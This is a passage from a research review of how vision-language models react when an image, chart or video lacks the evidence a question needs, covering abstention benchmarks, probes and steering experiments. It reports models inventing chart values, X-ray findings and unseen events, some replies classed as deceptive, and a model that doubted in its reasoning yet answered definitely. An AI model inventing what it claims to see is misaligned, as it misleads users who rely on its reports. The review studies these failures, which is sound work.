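That is a very large improvement, but the test closely resembles the training. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, which covers a broader range of unanswerable questions. GPT-5's abstention recall on it was 53%, against 44% for o3. The questions may be harder, but the smaller gain suggests that GPT-5 mainly learned to report the kinds of gap it had practised on. Because every chart in the CharXiv test was missing, the 9% doesn't show whether GPT-5 ever says a chart is missing when it is there.

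The training had not solved the problem in general either. In Asadi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 received no image but still wrote a full chest X-ray report, with a finding of no acute abnormality.

### "Only output an integer"

Four months after GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which did much worse than GPT-5.1 when the charts were missing. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company traces part of the problem to prompts that demanded a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer". It reports separate results for strict and lenient formats, which are the shares of questions that each model tried to answer without the chart:

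| Output format | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

A model should follow the user's formatting rules, but it should also say when it has no evidence, and it can't do both if it may answer only with an integer. OpenAI concludes that GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format. That choice has some justification, because a developer who asks for only an integer probably has a program that expects one, and a sentence about a missing chart might crash it. But a crash would at least alert someone to the problem, whereas an invented number is recorded along with the real ones.

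The format doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.2 attempted an answer more often than GPT-5.1. The same conflict applied to GPT-5.1, but its rate of attempting an answer hardly changed between the two formats. With strict formats, GPT-5.2's rate was about 55 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's. With lenient formats it was still 20 points higher, which OpenAI doesn't explain.

Developers can avoid the conflict by asking for a format that includes a way to decline. In an app that reads medicine labels, they could ask for "the dose in milligrams, or NONE if you cannot read it". GPT-5.2's result suggests that this matters more as models become better at following instructions exactly.

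OpenAI's figures of 87% for o3, 9% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 54% or 89% for GPT-5.2 can't be read as a trend, because OpenAI changed what it counted. For GPT-5 it counted replies that it classified as deceptive, and for GPT-5.2 it counted attempts to answer. A reply such as "I don't see a chart, but such values are often around 5" might count as an attempt without counting as deceptive. Comparisons within one table are safer. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns against directly comparing its scores for disallowed content with older ones that are not in the same table, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

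A company can also measure less deception overall while this problem gets worse. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.1 was deceptive in 7.7% of real ChatGPT traffic and GPT-5.2 in 1.6%.

### Later tests

For the later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested for deception differently. It took real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label deceptive behaviour. It used a similar method for GPT-5.6 but left out conversations that included images or other media. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for more context when a health question might be missing information.

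The closest later test is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, but without a working search tool, and counted how often they failed to admit that the tool didn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging because a missing tool resembles a missing image, but success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other. GPT-5.2 had done about as well as GPT-5.1 with broken browsing tools (9.1% against 9.4%) but far worse with missing charts.

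Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its results, scores Claude Mythos Preview at 93.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 80.8% when context is missing. The summary does not specify whether the missing context included images.

### One model, two kinds of question

In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on questions about pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same scene from two angles. The models had to count objects of a certain kind, judge whether the two views were consistent, or decide which of two objects was closer to a third. The researchers then asked the same questions without the photographs and counted how often each model explicitly said that it could not answer without them.

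| Model | Counting (700 questions) | Consistency (300) | Distance (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 8B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21 | 300 | 293 |

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, could evidently detect that the photographs were missing. It reported this for all but seven of the 600 consistency and distance questions, but for only 3% of the counting questions. It generally answered the other counting questions with a number, and it got about a quarter of all the counting questions right.

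A strict format alone can't explain the difference, because all three prompts had one. The consistency prompt allowed only "Answer: YES" or "Answer: NO", and Gemma broke that format to decline. The counting prompt required only an integer and "no explanation". The ban on explanations may have made the difference, or Gemma may make up numbers more readily than comparisons. Swapping the formats between the question types would help separate these possibilities.

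Judged by accuracy alone, Gemma would look like the worst of the four models on the questions where it was honest. Without photographs, it scored 0% on consistency and 1.7% on distance, while the others scored between 50% and 64%. LLaVA-OneVision-2 reached 50% on consistency by answering "yes" every time, as it also did with the photographs.

### Noticing an inadequate image

Failing a missing-image test is strong evidence that a model invents what it claims to see, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can tell what it cannot make out in an image. When the image is missing, the input contains no visual tokens, and a model could learn to respond to that one cue with "I don't see an image". Software could do the same without a model by checking for an attachment before sending the question. Recognizing that glare has hidden a dose is harder, because the visual tokens are still present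 and the model has to work out that they don't contain the number.

The results for GPT-5 fit this. It seldom gave deceptive replies about missing charts, but it seldom abstained on the unanswerable videos in Pramono and colleagues' test. GPT-5.2 did badly on missing charts and on the blurred labels in Oamen and colleagues' charts.

Gemma 4 declined all 300 consistency questions when the photographs were missing. When it had the photographs, it got 50.3% of the same questions right, about what random guessing would score. Suhas and colleagues gave no credit for declining, so Gemma would have scored well below 50% if it had declined many questions and guessed on the rest. It therefore seems to have answered nearly all of them, although it could not tell whether the two views matched.

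## Tests where the model can infer from clues or look again

Most of the tests so far let a model only answer or decline. A person who can't quite see something can also describe the part they do see, make a guess and say it's a guess, ask what the question means, or move closer.

### A half-hidden street sign

Suppose someone photographs a street sign and asks a model which street they are on. A branch covers the right half of the sign, leaving "KINGS". The model assigns a 60% probability to Kingsway because a shop behind the sign is called Kingsway Café.

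| Reply | What the person gets | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell the street name from this photo." | No false name | Throws away five legible letters |
| "It begins with 'Kings', but a branch hides the rest." | A nearly certain fact, which may be enough to find the street on a map | Doesn't help if two nearby streets begin that way |
| "Probably Kingsway, because the shop behind is Kingsway Café, but a branch hides half the sign." | The best guess, with a reason they can check | Wrong 40% of the time |
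| "Could you take another photo from further left?" | Possibly the full name | Takes time, and is useless if they took the photo last year |

One reply can combine several of these. Whether to ask for another photo depends on how good the best reply already is. Let *v* be the expected score of that reply, *q* the chance that a new photo settles the question, and *c* the cost of taking it, all on a scale where a right answer earns one point. If the new photo doesn't help, the model can still fall back on its first reply, so asking is worthwhile when

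q(1 − v) > c

If the reject rule deducts one point per error, the 60% guess is worth 0.2 points. Asking for a new photo that has a 90% chance of settling the answer is then worthwhile unless the penalty for asking is more than 0.72 points. If the model were already 95% sure, that limit would fall to 0.09 points, and asking would usually bother the user for little gain.

### Asking further questions before declining

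Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, built ReCoVERR, an early system that gathers evidence before declining to answer. They wanted selective prediction to withhold fewer correct answers. When they used selective prediction alone and allowed BLIP2, an open model from 2023, to be wrong on at most 10% of its answers, it answered about 4% of the questions in A-OKVQA and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

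ReCoVERR works as follows:

1. The vision-language model answers the question. If its confidence passes the threshold for the chosen error limit *r*, the system returns the answer.
2. Otherwise, a language model turns the question and answer into a statement *H*, such as "the floor tiles have two colours". An object detector and a captioning model also describe the image in words.
3. GPT-3.5 writes ten further questions about the image, and the vision-language model answers them.
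4. The system keeps each new answer *S* as evidence only if the model's confidence in it is at least 1 − *r* and it bears on the statement, which means that |P(H | S) − P(H | not S)| is at least 0.2. A language model estimates both probabilities.
5. If the collected evidence makes *H* at least 90% likely, the system returns the original answer. If not, it asks ten more questions, and after ten rounds it declines.

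In one case BLIP2 answered, with low confidence, that a floor had two colours of tile. Asked which colours they were, it confidently answered red and white, which confirmed its first answer. In another case the model guessed that a bus had the colours of the British flag. The answers to follow-up questions showed that the bus was yellow and blue, so ReCoVERR declined to answer. It could not suggest Sweden or Ukraine instead, because it can only confirm or drop the first answer.

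The table gives results on A-OKVQA, using the version with adjusted confidence scores where there was one. The last column is calculated from the others and shows how often the additional answers were wrong.

| Model and error limit | Coverage | Risk | Errors among the extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2, 10% | 3.4% → 23.6% | 4.1% → 14.0% | 16% |
| InstructBLIP, 10% | 26.4% → 38.7% | 8.5% → 11.8% | 19% |
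| LLaVA-1.5, 10% | 25.1% → 45.4% | 8.2% → 11.3% | 15% |
| BLIP2, 20% | 21.9% → 36.7% | 11.9% → 16.1% | 22% |
| InstructBLIP, 20% | 56.6% → 65.0% | 17.5% → 18.6% | 26% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 59.3% → 72.7% | 16.5% → 19.5% | 33% |

Coverage rose substantially, but risk also rose in every row, and the extra answers were always wrong more often than the limit allowed. Srinivasan and colleagues nonetheless say the gain came without a loss of accuracy. At the 20% limit, overall risk stayed within bounds only because the ordinary method had been more cautious than necessary. Lowering that method's threshold would also have raised coverage. A comparison at equal risk would show how much of the gain came from the questions.

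The method also depends on the model being right when it is confident. When the researchers accepted evidence at 50% confidence instead of 80%, BLIP2's risk rose from 16% to 28%. A model that confidently misreads the picture will collect false evidence that is all consistent.

### Cropping and zooming

ReCoVERR gathers answers to more questions about the same view. Many newer models can crop and enlarge part of an image before answering, which can recover detail missing from the first view.

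In *ZoomGain* (2026), giving four models a close-up of the right region along with the full image raised their accuracy by 44 to 48 percentage points, but the researchers chose the region. A model working alone has to notice that it can't see well enough and then find the right place, and the instructions for zoom tools generally depend on its ability to do both. *VisualNeedle* (2026), for example, prompts the model to crop whenever details are not clear enough to answer confidently, which gives a model that is confidently wrong no reason to crop.

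Zooming in also doesn't guarantee that a model examines the relevant part of an image. *Starve to Perceive* (2026) describes "lazy perception", in which a model calls the tool, crops a region that doesn't settle the question, and keeps the answer it had already formed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model can zoom in on an irrelevant region and still answer correctly, and that ordinary scoring doesn't detect this.

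Some evidence suggests that a second look can change a model's estimate of where a target is. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked the probability a model assigned to the target being in each part of an image. A crop of the right region made the model more certain. After a crop of a wrong region, the probability that the target was there fell to almost zero, and the model searched elsewhere.

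The crops can also help a separate selector decide whether to trust the answer. *SIEVES* (2026) tested this on Pixel-Reasoner, a model that zooms. On one benchmark, where the model was right 66% of the time, a selector that scored the visual evidence let through 44% of answers at 20% risk, compared with 4% for one that used token probabilities. At 10% risk, the evidence-based selector let through only 3%. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applied a similar idea to 1,440 claims about whether an object was in a picture. With errors limited to 5%, a filter that used only the overall image could let through 18% of the claims. Gathering more visual evidence modestly raised the AUROC for separating true claims from false ones, from 0.838 to 0.879.

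### Recognizing that another view is needed

Zooming doesn't help when something blocks the view. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such cases in simulated rooms, where they could hold the scene fixed and change only what the camera saw. For one set of questions, they put an obstacle between the camera and an object and measured how much of the object remained visible. If less than 5% was visible, the correct answer to questions about the object's position or size was "cannot determine".

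In the other set, two objects of the same kind were in plain view, but the camera stood closer to one of them, so equal objects looked different in size or the smaller object looked larger. A careful viewer can sometimes still answer correctly by allowing for perspective. But seven of the eight models chose the nearer object, which only looked larger, in 55% to 68% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 36%.

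Precision in the table is the share of a model's abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions. The last two columns cover the misleading viewpoints. In the first, the model had to pick the most informative of five views. In the second, it succeeded if it answered correctly, or if it abstained and then picked the right view.

| Model | Precision, hidden objects | Abstention recall, hidden objects | Picked the right view when asked | Answered correctly, or abstained and picked it |
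|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42% | 64% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 8% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 21% | 71% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 51% | 50% | 25% |

None of the eight models exceeded 55% in both precision and recall when abstaining, for either hidden objects or misleading viewpoints. They still did better than chance with hidden objects, where abstaining at random would have a precision of 22% because only 22% of the questions were unanswerable.

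GPT-5.4's low score in the last column seems to come from abstaining too rarely rather than from choosing the wrong view. It answered 15.6% of the misleading cases correctly and abstained on 16.7%. To reach its combined score of 28.5%, it must have picked the right view after about three quarters of its abstentions. This calculation is tentative because two of the open models have combined scores below their share of correct answers, which is impossible under the score's definition.

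A second view helped more than extra information about the first. On 209 misleading views, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 25% of the time. Adding a map of how far away everything was raised accuracy to 33%, but also made the model follow the misleading appearance more often. Adding a view from a better position raised accuracy to 51%.

The researchers also found a way to catch errors without an answer key. They took or collected photos of 35 pairs of real objects, each pair seen from two positions, and asked models which object was bigger. The objects' sizes don't change between photos, so a model that gives contradictory answers must be wrong at least once. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23, each time choosing the object that looked larger. Anyone with a phone camera could run the same check on any model by photographing two objects from two positions.

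In some tests, the model can change the scene or ask someone else to change it. *ProactiveBench* (2026) lets a model ask someone to move an obstacle, turn an object around or show an earlier frame. In *MG-VQA* (2026), models can push or grasp objects themselves. Telling weaker models to search made them move more things, but this helped only when they could use what they uncovered.

### Questions a robot should not answer

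In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first checked how often this problem comes up by asking 50 people to watch first-person videos of homes and then write questions for a household robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked something the robot would need to answer.

For the AbstainEQA benchmark, annotators rewrote 1,636 answerable questions into ones where the right response is to abstain, in five categories. The table compares people with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models.

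| Category | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs physical action | What is inside a closed box? | 61% | 99% |
| Unclear which object | What is on the white cabinet, when there are several? | 4% | 89% |
| Information not available | What is the area of the bedroom? | 86% | 99% |
| False premise | What is the teddy bear made of, when there is none? | 40% | 94% |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15% | 75% |
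| **All** | | **43%** | **91%** |

The figures are abstention recall, so they don't measure how often people declined questions they could have answered. The average also mixes very different failures. A robot asked about one of several white cabinets could reasonably describe what is on each, and an opinion about a painting harms nobody. Gemini did best where the footage plainly lacked the information, the category closest to "I can't tell from this image".

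Unclear questions also affected how the robot moved. The researchers changed only the wording of the questions, not the destinations. One robot system reached its target for 77% of the clear questions but only 61% of the unclear ones, and it processed 43% more frames when the questions were unclear. Some of its routes became longer and others stopped too soon.

Training on unanswerable questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention recall from 27% to 83%, but recall was still 83% when the researchers replaced the videos with random footage. A version trained on the text alone reached 86%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85%. The model had learned which words tend to appear in unanswerable questions, and it abstained almost entirely on that basis.

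### Choosing between a list and a question

When it isn't clear which object someone means, the best response depends on how many objects they could mean. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) sorts 7,200 questions about photographs into four levels of ambiguity. The model should answer a clear question directly. If the question says "this" but only one object stands out, the model should infer that object is meant. With two or three candidates, it should cover them all, for example by saying what each of two baseball players is doing. With five or more, it should ask which one is meant, as when someone asks "What shape is this furniture?" about a crowded living room.

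GPT-5 gave the expected response to 90% of the clear questions but to under 1% of the questions at each other level. The second-level result is misleading because the expected response there is also a direct answer, and the grader apparently counted it only if the model showed that it had worked out what "this" meant. The results for listing and asking are more informative. Even after a prompt explained the four options, GPT-5 listed the candidates in 11% of the cases that called for a list and asked a question in 5% of the cases that called for one.

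Training changed this sharply. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters came to list in 82% of the relevant cases and to ask for clarification in 86%. Asking was useful, because the model answered 80 of 100 of the most ambiguous questions correctly when Jang and Kim supplied a one-sentence clarification for each.

People don't fully agree on when to ask. Three annotators judged 50 questions at each level, and their majority choice matched the expected strategy in nearly all the clear cases, but in only 32 of the 50 that called for a list and 32 of the 50 that called for a question. The reward is also debatable, because during training a reply with the right strategy earned 0.7 points even if it misdescribed the image, while a reply with the wrong strategy earned nothing, however accurate it was. The trained Qwen model still made ungrounded statements in 19% of its replies.

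### ClueProbe: partial evidence in ordinary video

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies clear questions about footage that shows only part of what is needed to answer them, whereas AQuA pairs clear pictures with vague questions. The paper's benchmark, ClueProbe, has 1,721 questions about 598 silent clips of everyday activities.

The gaps were already in the footage, because the object is out of frame, too small, or relevant only before or after the clip. Annotators labelled a question "guessable" if a visible clue narrowed the answer to a few candidates. In one clip, only the neck of an instrument and the fingers pressing its strings are visible, so the instrument is probably a guitar, a bass or a ukulele. By contrast, nothing in a video from a head-mounted camera reveals the colour of the wearer's hair.

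With an ordinary prompt, the ten models on average gave an answer that fitted the clue for 77% of the guessable questions, but marked it as a guess for only 1%. Without the video they gave a fitting answer for 48%, so the clues account for part of their success and general knowledge for the rest. When a second prompt offered the choice of answering, guessing or declining, most models declined more often rather than guessing. GPT-6.1 Terra was the exception and gave a suitable answer marked as a guess for 50% of the guessable questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 24% and Qwen3-VL 8B for 2%.

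The researchers changed either the footage or the question, keeping the other fixed, to see how each affected the responses. The table shows how often three models declined to answer under the ordinary prompt.

| Test | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable question, original clip | 40% | 27% | 12% |
| The same, plus a claim that the video clearly shows the answer | 56% | 41% | 13% |
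| The same, plus a wrong suggested answer | 66% | 39% | 0% |
| Answerable question, black clip | 73% | 43% | 3% |
| Answerable question, unrelated clip | 59% | 67% | 20% |

The models' answers depended on the footage. With the clip, Qwen accepted a correct suggestion for 95% of the answerable questions and a wrong one for 6%. Without the clip, those rates were 50% and 40%. The footage had much less effect on whether Qwen declined to answer. For example, it answered "guitar" to one question about an instrument whether the clip was present, absent, black or unrelated.

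The two commercial models noticed black and unrelated clips more often than natural gaps. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that blanking out footage tests whether a model can spot an anomaly, and overstates its ability to judge evidence. That is plausible and fits the results from missing-image tests, but the comparison isn't exact because the clips they replaced belonged to answerable questions, while the natural gaps came with different questions. Oddly, Terra declined 48% of the unanswerable questions in the full set with the video, but only 5% without it. Terra seems to decline when it inspects footage and doesn't find the answer, so it rarely declines when it has no footage to inspect.

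### Whether inviting inference invites invention

One objection to marked guesses is that they let a model make things up as long as it adds "probably". ClueProbe has evidence for and against this.

Results on "why" questions support the objection. Six of the eight open models guessed at reasons at least as often without a clue as with one. Asked why someone in a silent clip had turned their head, two models cited a sound. Terra was more selective, guessing 68% of the time with a clue and 33% without. Showing Qwen three worked examples, including a guess labelled as one, made it guess more but also decline fewer unanswerable questions, so it answered more often without getting better at judging evidence.

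The best evidence for the other side comes from an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-VL 8B on the same 546 questions. Only the target replies for the 147 guessable questions differed. One copy learned to decline those questions, and the other learned to say "Probably X, because C", where C is the visible clue. The results are for the prompt that offers all three choices.

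| | Before training | Trained to decline | Trained to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable marked guess, guessable questions | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| Declined, guessable questions | 51% | 92% | 31% |
| Declined, unanswerable questions | 87% | 99% | 87% |
| Declined, answerable questions | 3% | 16% | 2% |

The second copy guessed on 48% of the guessable questions, 9% of the unanswerable ones and 7% of the answerable ones, so permission to guess did not simply lead it to invent answers. The copy trained only to decline declined far too many questions, even when the video showed the answer.

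A third copy of the model, trained with both the ordinary prompt and the one with three choices, made suitable guesses more often (50%), but it declined only 64% of questions about a black clip, down from nearly 100% before training. It also adopted wrong suggestions more often (46% of the time, compared with 28%), although it usually hedged, and the share it stated as fact fell from 23% to 7%.

The hedges were informative. For every model that guessed at least 20 times, definite answers were right more often than guesses, by 16 to 44 percentage points. Terra's definite answers were right 92% of the time and its guesses 66%. The scoring of guesses is generous, because a guess at a guessable question counts as right if it fits the clue, whether or not it is true. The researchers also tested the trained models on 300 questions about what someone in a video would do next, where the real outcome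 was known. Only about a third of the guesses were correct, so "possibly" would be a more accurate hedge for them than "probably".

Models also guess without being invited to, contrary to what the objection assumes. Under the ordinary prompt, all ten models gave definite answers to at least 93% of the guessable questions, so they were already presenting inferences as fact. For the person looking at the street sign, "Probably Kingsway, because of the café" is safer than "Kingsway" alone, because they can look at the café and judge how strong a clue it is.

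## Evidence from inside the model

If a model reads the half-covered sign as "Kingsway" without expressing uncertainty, it may have failed to detect the branch, or it may have detected that letters were missing and answered anyway. Sharper vision would fix the first problem but not the second. In open models, researchers can look for the difference in the activations. Linear probes test whether the activations contain information about missing evidence, and steering tests whether that information affects the reply.

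The fullest study of this kind is TRAPSBench, in which Pramono and colleagues examined both the replies and the activations.

### How the models behaved

The researchers made their videos with a physics simulator, so they know how every scene ends. The benchmark has 1,404 matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable items, divided into four sets. In the first set, an opaque wall hides the event that decides the outcome. In the second, tiny differences decide the outcome, as when dice tumble down steps. The unanswerable video in this set stops before the scene ends. The other two sets reuse the answerable videos and change only the question. Some of the new questions ask for a detail that the video can't show, and others make no sense, such as asking what the red colour weighs.

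As before, the score is accuracy × (abstention recall − false abstention). These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the prompt did not mention abstaining:

| Set | Pairs | Accuracy | Abstention recall | False abstention | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by a wall | 202 | 73.9% | 44.1% | 2.6% | 0.306 |
| Wall scenes, altered question | 202 | 76.6% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 0.293 |
| Cut short | 500 | 53.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 0.222 |
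| Cut scenes, altered question | 500 (450 scored) | 49.7% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.347 |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.739 × (0.441 − 0.026) = 0.307, which matches the reported score apart from rounding. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four rows, 0.292. None of the other 15 models scored higher.

A second, more permissive prompt added an instruction to reply "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient. The best overall score rose to 0.568, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning budget. That model's abstention recall rose from 30% to 86%, while its false abstention rose only from 1.5% to 4.9%. A model's score can't exceed its accuracy, which was 71% for Gemini, so wrong answers now lowered its score more than poor abstention did. The instruction helped some small models much less. Gemma 4 E4B's recall rose from 43% to 76%, but its false abstention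 rose from 3% to 26%.

Like other tests built on answerable and unanswerable questions, the score can penalise a model for honestly saying that it can't make out the answer. In the original version of the benchmark, the models named the colour on top of a die correctly in only 25.5% of the answerable dice videos, compared with 17% for guessing among six colours. A model that admitted it couldn't follow the dice would have lost points for false abstention.

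The grading also has a flaw. Three language models judged the replies from the text alone and were instructed to count "neither" as abstaining when a question offers two choices. One reply that the researchers present as proper hesitation says a ball "will not enter either bin", but this is an answer, because the question also offered "somewhere else" as a choice.

When the models failed to abstain, they mostly described events that were not in the video. The researchers sampled about 100 such failures from each of six models and found invented events in between 87% and 99% of them. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the times at which a hidden object entered, hit a wall and bounced back.

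### A model that overrode its own doubt

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which partly shows how they reached the answer. Pramono and colleagues found doubt about the evidence in 17% to 24% of these reasoning texts in the sampled failures, although the replies that followed were definite. The rate was highest for Qwen3-VL Think, which might write that it couldn't see the outcome and then give one anyway.

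Reasoning seems to have made Qwen less likely to abstain. Under the standard prompt, it abstained on 29% of the unanswerable items, while a version without written reasoning abstained on 38%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, abstaining on 49% when it reasoned and 34% when it didn't. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training rewarded fluent reasoning that commits to an answer, but they did not test this.

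The two Qwen models also switched order under the permissive prompt, with the reasoning version abstaining on 74% of the unanswerable items and the other on 66%. A fixed habit of overriding doubt would not explain this reversal. The wording of the standard prompt may be part of the reason, since it told the models that they were part of a robot and should analyse the scene briefly, "then provide your final answer". A model that takes this literally will give an answer even if it concluded in its reasoning that it could not tell.

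The doubt rates come only from failures, so they can't show how often doubt led to abstention. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. Probes avoid this second problem because they don't depend on what the model writes.

### The probe

For the main probing experiment, the researchers ran both halves of every pair through Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, and recorded its activations at 37 layers. At each layer, the probe turns the activations *h* into a probability:

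P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

Probes trained and tested on the same set separated the two kinds of item perfectly from the first layer onwards. In the first set, though, a probe only needs to detect a wall, which appears in just one video of each pair.

Pramono and colleagues therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another. These are six of the twelve combinations for Qwen3-VL-8B:

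| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC, invented answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Cut scenes, altered question | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Wall | Wall scenes, altered question | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Cut short | Wall | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Wall | Cut short | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Wall scenes, altered question | Cut short | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Cut scenes, altered question | Wall scenes, altered question | 0.57 | 0.51 |

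The probe might also detect only that the model is about to abstain. To check this, the researchers limited the last column to unanswerable items for which the model had invented an answer, together with their answerable partners. Most of the results fell only slightly. This matters most for the cut scenes with altered questions, because the model had abstained on 63% of those. It had abstained on only 9% of the cut videos themselves, so the restriction removed few items and could hardly have changed the result.

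Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, which come from different developers, gave similar results. The researchers grouped the transfers by whether the scene, the kind of gap or both changed, and each group's average AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.91 for these two models. The averages stayed in that range when only invented answers counted.

### Whether the probe detects the wall

A cut video has no wall, so a probe that had only learned to detect walls should fail on it. The transfer results therefore rule out wall detection alone as the explanation. But in both sets, the answerable video shows the decisive event and the unanswerable one doesn't, so a probe could still learn to detect whether a collision or a landing appears on screen, regardless of the question.

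The altered questions provide a better reply because both items in each pair use the same video, so no property of the video alone can separate them. Yet a probe trained on the wall scenes reached 0.91 on one of these sets and 0.88 on the other, so it must detect something that depends on the question as well as the video. For the cut scenes, this could be a general sign that something is odd, since a hidden collision and a question about the weight of a colour are both unusual. That explanation fits less well for the wall scenes, where the altered questions are about details the video doesn't reveal.

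The researchers' choice of layers weakens all these figures. For each combination, they used the test set's labels to pick the best of 37 layers, then reported that layer's score. The sets differ in many ways that a probe can pick up, so even a probe that had learned something irrelevant might score well above 0.5 at some layers and well below it at others. The highest score would then be respectable by luck. The best layers ranged from 2 to 36, with no consistent pattern across the kinds of transfer.

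This probably doesn't explain away a score of 0.91, but nobody can say how much to deduct. Researchers can easily address the problem by choosing the layer on a third set, or by repeating the whole procedure with shuffled training labels to see how high the best of 37 layers scores. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a similar control, in which a probe has to learn random labels, to show how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that when two sets of items define the property under test, researchers also need to compare the probe with the best classifier they can build from surface differences.

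Pramono and colleagues ran one analysis at a fixed layer, 32, with a simpler classifier that assigns each item to the nearer of two averages. It detected 89% of the scenes where something went behind a wall, but only 47% of those under a bridge and 34% of those at a tunnel exit. For scenes the researchers had cut short, the rates ranged from 7% for dice to 18% for balls falling through pins. A shift in the cutoff between sets could explain part of the drop. Even so, the pattern suggests that the signal is strongest where the obstruction is most visible, as one would expect if the classifier were partly detecting the obstruction.

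The most direct check would be a video in which a wall hides nothing important. If the probe flags that video too, it is detecting walls rather than missing information. Chandu and colleagues used the same idea when they painted irrelevant objects out of photographs.

### From decodable to used

Even if the probe detects missing evidence, the model may not use that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could reliably recover a grammatical property from models that could not use it for their task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use.

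*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that vision-language models often attend to the right part of a picture and still answer wrongly, and that highlighting this part improves their answers. The information had reached the model but had too little influence on the reply.

Steering tests for influence directly. Pramono and colleagues averaged the activations at one layer over the unanswerable items in a set, subtracted the average for the answerable items, and scaled the result to length one:

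v = (mean h, unanswerable − mean h, answerable) / length of that difference

They then ran the model on a different set. For answerable items, they added 10*v* to the activations at every token to push the model towards abstaining. For unanswerable items, they subtracted 10*v* to push it towards answering. The table shows how abstention rates changed, averaged over eight combinations of sets with 50 pairs each.

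| Model | Prompt | Answerable, pushed to abstain | Unanswerable, pushed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Standard | 0% → 1% | 10% → 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Permissive | 11% → 54% | 67% → 32% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Standard | 3% → 17% | 47% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Permissive | 25% → 39% | 78% → 70% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Standard | 13% → 50% | 41% → 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Permissive | 16% → 50% | 52% → 34% |

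In Qwen, the same push that made the model abstain on half of the answerable videos under the permissive prompt had almost no effect under the standard one. The researchers conclude that the standard prompt closes a gate between the internal signal and the reply. The signal was present even without permission to abstain, since all the directions in the table come from activations recorded under that condition. But the gate was only partial in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, so it is not a general feature of these systems. The standard prompt required a final answer, so the gate in Qwen may simply reflect the model following instructions more strictly.

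### What the steering direction represents

Steering that causes abstention might only make the words "I don't know" more likely. The permissive prompt offers those exact words as a reply, so a direction that only made them more likely would have more effect under that prompt. That would also produce the gate in Qwen.

Steering Gemma worked best at layer 35, close to the output, where it raised abstention on answerable items from 24% to 57%. Steering at layer 17 did not raise abstention at all. The researchers take this as a sign that the bottleneck lies near the output, but the result is equally consistent with the direction acting on the choice of words.

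Steering away from abstention gives somewhat better evidence. Under the permissive prompt, it cut Qwen's abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. The original abstentions occurred without steering, so the direction seems to affect something that ordinary abstention depends on. Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could still reflect a general style of hedging. They suggest copying activations between the two halves of a pair to find which activations natural abstention relies on, but they haven't done this yet.

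The effect of steering Qwen also depends heavily on which videos it is given. The next table shows how often Qwen abstained on answerable videos under the permissive prompt after a push of 10*v*. Without a push, it abstained on none of the sampled wall-set videos and 18% of the cut-set videos.

| Direction taken from | Answerable videos, wall set | Answerable videos, cut set |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 46% | 90% |
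| Wall scenes, altered question | 48% | 100% |
| Cut short | 2% | 70% |
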